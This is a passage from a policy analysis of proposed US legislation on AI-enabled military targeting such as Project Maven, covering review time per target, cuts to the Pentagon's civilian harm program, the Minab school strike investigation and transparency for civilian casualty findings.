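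By the time a commander approves a strike, several people may have accepted the same label from the targeting software. H.R. 9729 would require a second source in such a case, although another look at the same satellite image might meet that requirement. Gillibrand's proposed rule on uncertain results would help only if someone noticed the uncertainty.

Schiff's bill has some of the most detailed weapons rules of the seven, but they would probably not apply to any part of this strike. If an autonomous drone had made the same mistake about the truck, the bill would have required a designated commander, a record of the decision and tests with civilians present.

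### Whether targeting software is a weapon system

Schiff's bill never defines "weapon system", but there is a reasonable argument that Maven is one. In the Senate text, semi-autonomous weapon systems include those that identify potential targets, point them out to operators, prioritize them and advise on when to fire. Maven does much of this. The main rules also cover systems that recommend "courses of action", which is a function of planning software rather than missiles. The bill exempts covered systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, and this exemption would be largely unnecessary if the rules never applied to software that doesn't itself fire weapons. Maven would not qualify for the exemption because it also ranks options and passes on strike orders.

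The text probably does not cover Maven, though, because each of these definitions begins with a weapon system, and a semi-autonomous one must be intended to "engage" targets. Maven leaves that to an aircraft or a missile. A separate exemption removes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Department could therefore concede that Maven performs every function on the list and still deny that it is a weapon. The case for covering Maven is stronger than it would be for a program that only labels images, because a Maven user can order a strike. Schiff could settle the question by extending his bill to software that nominates, ranks or assigns targets.

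S. 4707, the Coons and Reed bill, is better suited to targeting software because it covers AI capabilities as well as weapons. It doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability", but it requires a review before development to check that "commanders, operators, and analysts" can exercise judgment. Analysts don't fire weapons, so the drafters evidently had software like Maven in mind.

It is unclear whether the bill covers Maven, because its list of exempt weapons contains a contradictory entry for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A strict reading exempts nothing, so Maven stays covered, while a broad reading exempts everything that isn't a weapon, which would leave the rules on AI capabilities with almost nothing to regulate.

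The exemption could also be read to apply only to unarmed machines that act by themselves, such as a driverless supply truck, and not to programs that advise people. A court would probably prefer that reading because it gives both provisions an effect. But a case may never reach a court, and the Department could plausibly argue for the broad exemption. Section 1647 contains the same exemption, and Congress could add "except software that supports decisions to use force" to both texts.

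### How much time reviewers have

If 20 people are on duty at all hours and spend half their time reviewing targets, together they do 14,400 minutes of review a day. The figure of 20 comes from the Army exercises, and the real staff for Iran may have been much larger.

| Assumptions | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, with two people checking each one separately | 7 minutes per person |
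| 1,000 targets, with 100 people on duty | 72 minutes |
| 400 targets a day, as later in the campaign | 36 minutes |
| 5,000 targets a day | 3 minutes |

These averages don't show bottlenecks. If one lawyer is on duty at a time and must see all 1,000 files, the lawyer on duty has 86 seconds per file, however many analysts there are. With four on duty and the files split among them, each lawyer would have almost six minutes per file.

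Planning ahead changes the result as much as hiring does. If staff had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets before the war, they could spend five minutes rechecking each of those and still have 52 minutes for each of the 200 new ones. They would need to recheck because intelligence goes out of date, as it reportedly had before the strike on the school in Minab.

The best defense of the tenfold increase is that a faster pace doesn't have to mean less analysis of each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. At that ratio, a target that took ten hours got 18 minutes of analysis. If software cut the gathering to 42 minutes, an analyst could handle ten times as many targets and still give each one 18 minutes.

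An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting another five times faster. Combined with the earlier tenfold gain, that would cut the time for a target from ten hours to 12 minutes, which is less than the analysis alone used to take. People would then have to either think less about each target or leave some of the thinking to the software, and experiments on automation bias give reason to worry about both.

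### Ways to close the gap

Just Security finds that none of the proposals deals with the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. Schiff's bill comes closest because it includes optional tests of whether weapon operators have enough time to think.

Congress could set minimum conditions for review. Before approving a target, a reviewer would need the original image, its date, and a note of which claims in the file came from software. Commanders would object, fairly, that a fixed review time makes no sense when a launcher is about to fire. An exception for imminent attacks, with a review afterward, would address this. They would also object, fairly, that an exhausted analyst can look at a screen for ten minutes without learning anything. That is a reason to require particular checks, such as opening the most recent image, and to record how long they took.

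A limit on tempo would meet more resistance. At the 2 March briefing, Defense Secretary Hegseth boasted of "no stupid rules of engagement", and Just Security notes that the military tends to object to limits on pace or scale. The military's best argument is that speed protects people. Iran's missile and drone launches fell sharply after the first four days, which CSIS partly attributes to the attacks on Iran's launchers and stockpiles. A slower first wave might have let Iran fire more missiles at American bases and Gulf cities.

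That objection is strong against a flat cap on strikes but weaker against a cap on how many new targets each reviewer may clear in a shift. If the 20 people in the example had to spend at least 20 minutes on each target, they could clear up to 720 new targets a day, well above the 300 to 500 that American forces struck later in the campaign. The cap need not have slowed the first day much, because staff could have reviewed the long-standing list in advance. A commander who wanted more targets could add reviewers, although experienced ones are hard to find during a war.

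The remaining option is to check the earlier steps. Each week, testers could take a random sample of images that Maven labeled, along with some in which it found nothing, and have analysts label them without seeing Maven's answers. They could also check a sample of summaries against the original reports. The Department would then know the current error rates and could break them down by terrain and season.

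Rules for every output would be impractical because they would overwhelm the staff. Stanley's declaration says that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, which he equates to as many as six million pages of text. Some of that work concerns recruitment and readiness. The duty should therefore begin when an output enters a target file, and testers should check a sample.

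Officers might also object that a person already checks each target before the strike, but that person sees only what is in the file. Sampling would delay strikes less than the other options because testers can do it separately. It could reveal that Maven mistakes water trucks for launchers before another such error reaches a colonel. The lawyer would still have only 86 seconds, so Congress would also need to set review conditions.

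## Civilian harm assessment and public transparency

Checks before a strike will miss some mistakes, and the military then has to find out whom it hit and why. The Department of Defense built a system for this after 2022 and has dismantled much of it since early 2025. The seven bills barely connect to that system, even though a log of what the software did is of little use unless somebody investigates the strike.

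### From a report of harm to a finding

The 2019 NDAA requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. Just Security recounts that the Department of Defense went further after press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published in August 2022, set out 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025.

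The plan called for several new kinds of staff. Civilian environment teams would help commanders understand who lives near a target and how they use the buildings. Red teams would challenge the planners' conclusions to catch misidentified targets. Harm assessment cells would investigate casualties after a strike. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress also required by law, would train and advise the rest. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an internal policy also known as Instruction 3000.17, made these aims standing duties.

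If a relative reports that a bomb killed a family in a farmhouse, staff first check whether American forces were operating there at the time. If they were, an assessment cell compares the report with strike records, imagery and outside evidence. The cell must decide whether American operations "more likely than not" caused the harm, a standard quoted in NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties*. A finding that they did may not explain why the harm occurred, so a commander may order a fuller investigation.

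The system had gaps even at its best. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that only a few commands had practiced using their assessment cells. The Joint Staff had not issued minimum standards, such as a list of questions every assessment should answer. It also had not set a common level of certainty required to identify a target, so "confirmed" could mean different things at different headquarters.

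### What the Department cut

The inspector general reported that by February 2025 the Department was more than halfway through most of the plan's 11 objectives. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or shrinking the center, and the Army also wanted to scrap the instruction. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee did not meet from January through at least September 2025. The Army stopped funding a civilian harm database due in October 2025, though tests had found serious faults in it.

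The center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which draws on the center's unpublished annual report. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions. He also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents of reported harm in Iran. These were not US findings, but checking such reports was the job of the staff that the center and CENTCOM had lost.

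While it was losing staff, the center developed an AI assistant that analyzes information about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent. It could help a great deal in a fast campaign, and a defense official told The Intercept that a related tool using Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". But the 97 percent figure measures only speed. The assistant would still miss a new school if it relied on an old map, and the published account gives no error rate.

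### What the law still requires

None of these cuts changed the statutes. As of the inspector general's report, the Department still had to have and follow a casualty policy, record and investigate allegations uniformly, and give the public a way to submit them. It also had to run the center, although it had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal that requirement.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the Department complies because it has named the responsible official and the center still has full-time staff. He also said that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that he expected to finish reviewing it by the end of 2026. The inspector general rejected the compliance argument because the law gives the official and the center specific duties. For example, the center needed the abandoned database for three of the nine purposes the law sets for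 it.

The inspector general concluded only that the Department "may not comply" with its policy. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now" (Army Times, 2026). Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of harm assessments, called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" in an interview with The Intercept (2026).

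Colby's reply is weak on compliance but somewhat persuasive on staffing, because the inspector general cited no minimum number of people and nine can keep a center open. However, at least one command seems to have lacked even a way to receive reports. When Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of casualties from the January raid on Venezuela, it learned that the command had no mechanism for handling such evidence.

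### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, and other reported death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 175. President Trump said Iran had done it. Within days, the research group Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

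American forces were attacking an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base next to the school. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes preliminary findings that CENTCOM created the coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The error could therefore have been found, although an analyst who saw only the old file would have had little reason to suspect it.

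Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military also overlooked a note identifying the site as a school, and that the intelligence databases had flaws.

As of mid-2026, nobody had publicly shown that an AI error caused the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people, and CENTCOM declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had any role, citing the investigation. Maven's wide use in the campaign makes some role plausible, but software can also repeat a mistake in its data. A program that ranked targets from a database still listing the school as part of a naval base could put the school near the top while working as designed.

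In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible. She cites the 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. Her argument fits what is known about Minab better than blaming a rogue algorithm does. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

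It is unclear whether the staff the Department cut would have prevented the strike. Under the plan, civilian environment teams and red teams were meant to do work such as looking for a school beside a base. But if commanders bypassed the warnings they had, they might have bypassed another one. The stronger reason to restore the staff is that somebody has to work out which of these failures mattered, and officials told The Intercept that the center's remaining employees are not allowed to investigate Minab.

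### The records each bill would have left

The table shows what each proposal would have given investigators, beyond the military's ordinary files, if targeting software helped select or check the school as a target.

| Proposal | Useful records | Main weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | None | Adds no rules for targeting software abroad |
| Coons and Reed | None required | Only a general yearly report |
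| Schiff | After-action report to Congress | Detailed strike records cover weapons, not Maven |
| Gillibrand | Logs fit for an investigation, and the program's documented assumptions | Doesn't list what the logs must contain |
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Target data, decision logic and operator actions | Only as far as "practicable" |
| WARP Act | None | Studies skills, not strikes |
| H.R. 9729 | Identity of those responsible | No record of the second source |
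| Senate committee, section 1647 | Much the same as Kelly's | May leave out software used early in targeting |
| House, section 1502 | Incident report on unintended harm | No log of the targeting decision |

Gillibrand's bill would probably have helped investigators most. If the documentation recorded an assumption that database entries were current, they could ask who had checked this for Minab. The logs might also show whether anyone opened a recent image.

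The records Kelly would require could show what the operator saw, but his rule on incident reports fits the case badly because it covers unintended or forbidden targets. The commander presumably intended to hit that building, believing it was military. Lawyers could also argue that the rules of engagement allowed an attack on what everyone honestly believed was a naval facility. The unit might still have to report a "human-machine interaction failure", but only if it recognized the mistake as one.

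The most important evidence at Minab may be the warnings, but a record of the software's decision logic would not include a warning in an analyst's email. Capturing such warnings would require the target file to include every unresolved objection and the name of the person who overrode it. None of the seven bills clearly requires this.

### What is missing from all of them

None of the Senate bills systematically requires a pre-deployment assessment of how an AI system may affect civilians, as Just Security points out. The House bill by Beyer, Jacobs and Barrett doesn't either. Schiff's requirement for tests with civilians present comes closest, but it covers only weapons. To assess a targeting program, testers could give it old files on 200 sites, 20 of which have since become schools or clinics, and count how many of those 20 it flags. A program can pass software tests and a legal review,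 which the Department might say it already conducts, and still have no way to detect that a barracks is now a school.

Better software might have helped at Minab. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope for software that automatically checks targets against public services such as Google Maps and could send anomalies to a person for review. This seems worth building, since the information about the school was public. It would need a rule about who may dismiss a flag, because a flag can be ignored like any other warning.

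The bills also don't require harm assessments to record what AI contributed to the strike. The Department can therefore investigate hundreds of deaths without learning whether the same program was used in many of the strikes. Adding the missing list of standard questions would be the natural way to fix this. Each assessment could state which software the staff used, which claims in the target file came from it, how old the underlying data was and whether anyone had objected. It should also state when AI played no part, because a blank could otherwise mean that nobody asked.

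The incident repositories in several proposals don't fill this gap, because they mostly collect system failures, and at Minab there may have been no software failure to report. An assessment cell might establish that children died but send nothing to the engineers. Congress could require units to give assessment cells the relevant logs after any credible report of civilian harm, and require the cells to send their findings to whoever maintains the software.

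The bills also would not entitle victims' families to an explanation of AI's role or create a new route to compensation. Existing law requires a policy on acknowledging and responding to civilian harm, and past responses have included *ex gratia* payments, which the United States makes without admitting legal liability. Paying families in Iran during a war would be difficult, but officials could give them an explanation before any payment and without revealing how an algorithm works. For Minab, they might tell families that the file was out of date, that people had warned about it, and who decided to go ahead.

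One clause in Kelly's S. 4682 addresses the wider system by requiring a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the under secretary for policy. Just Security calls this protection valuable but notes that the clause isn't specific to AI and doesn't interact with the rest of the bill. The clause would not entitle the office to the bill's targeting records or incident reports. The center's experience also suggests that requiring an office by law does not guarantee it enough staff.

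### Who gets to know

Investigators need the most detail. The Minab inquiry was due to interview everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Interviews can explain why someone ignored a warning, but investigators also need logs, because people forget what was on a screen months earlier. Independence matters too. CNN reporting carried by KEYT describes the investigation as independent, but its findings went in April to CENTCOM, whose staff had created the coordinates. An official attributed the delay that followed to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That may be true, but a command with so much at stake should not control the timetable.

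Congress had to ask for the findings of the Iran school strike investigation. Lawmakers demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), about three months after CENTCOM received them. The deployment notices required by the bills would not have covered the strike. The twice-yearly reports in Schiff's bill could have, but only if the Department had first decided that AI was involved. None of the bills sets a deadline for giving Congress the findings of a civilian harm investigation.

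Under the 2018 NDAA, the Department of Defense began sending the defense committees an annual report on operations confirmed or reasonably suspected to have caused civilian casualties. A similar report could also describe AI's role in each case, which would let members see patterns that a single inquiry can't show.

The bills would give the public very little information. Slotkin's requires unclassified notices of waivers, and Kelly's requires published testing standards, but neither would provide information about a particular strike. Reports already promised to the public have also been delayed. The center's annual report, dated 4 April 2026, was supposed to go on a public website, but the Department had not posted it by 20 July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the Minab report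 until after the November midterm elections. It is unclear whether the Department has since released it.

### Secrecy, summaries and audits

Some of the secrecy is justified. If an enemy learned that a program treats a painted playground as proof of a school, it could paint one beside a barracks. A full report might also reveal which satellites were monitoring Minab or expose an intelligence source. Releasing testimony too early could influence other witnesses, and early casualty counts are often wrong.

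None of those reasons justifies withholding the basic cause indefinitely. The New York Times reported the preliminary finding of American responsibility on 11 March, less than two weeks after the strike. Silence after that protected few military secrets about the age of the file and left the families and the public to rely on anonymous officials. If the report of a plan to wait for an election is accurate, the plan has no obvious security rationale.

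Congress could require the Department to publish an unclassified summary within, for example, 90 days of a credible report that a strike killed civilians. The summary would state whether American forces were responsible, how many people probably died, the main cause in general terms, whether AI contributed and what the Department had changed. A classified annex could hold the images, software details and names of sources. If investigators needed longer, the Department would publish what it knew and set a new date. Outsiders could check the published account, although a general explanation such as "outdated intelligence" can leave out a great deal.

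An independent audit would address that problem better. Auditors with security clearances from the inspector general's office or the Government Accountability Office could examine a sample of closed cases and report publicly on whether the summaries were fair. The inspector general's review of the civilian harm program shows that this can work, because the published version omits some passages but still describes what the Department stopped doing and what the law requires.

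It also shows how an audit can fail. Officials under the under secretary for policy refused to let the inspector general's team observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. Both final recommendations remained unresolved when the inspector general published them. An audit requirement should therefore guarantee access to logs and require a written answer to each recommendation, with a copy to Congress. Summaries and audits would work best together, since audits are more independent but slower than summaries, which come from the institution under scrutiny.

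### Force outside armed conflict

The bills are based mainly on the law of war, which permits attacks on military targets even when civilians die, if the deaths are not excessive. Just Security points out that the bills contain little about international human rights law, the main body of law on lethal force outside armed conflict. Under that law, officials may generally kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life.

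American attacks on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific had killed more than 220 people by July 2026, according to The Intercept. The Trump administration maintains that it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, while Just Security treats the dead as civilians killed outside any armed conflict. Even if an operator supervised every step and the logs showed that software had correctly identified a smuggling boat, investigators applying human rights law would still have to ask whether anyone aboard posed an immediate threat to life and whether the Coast Guard could have stopped the boat instead.
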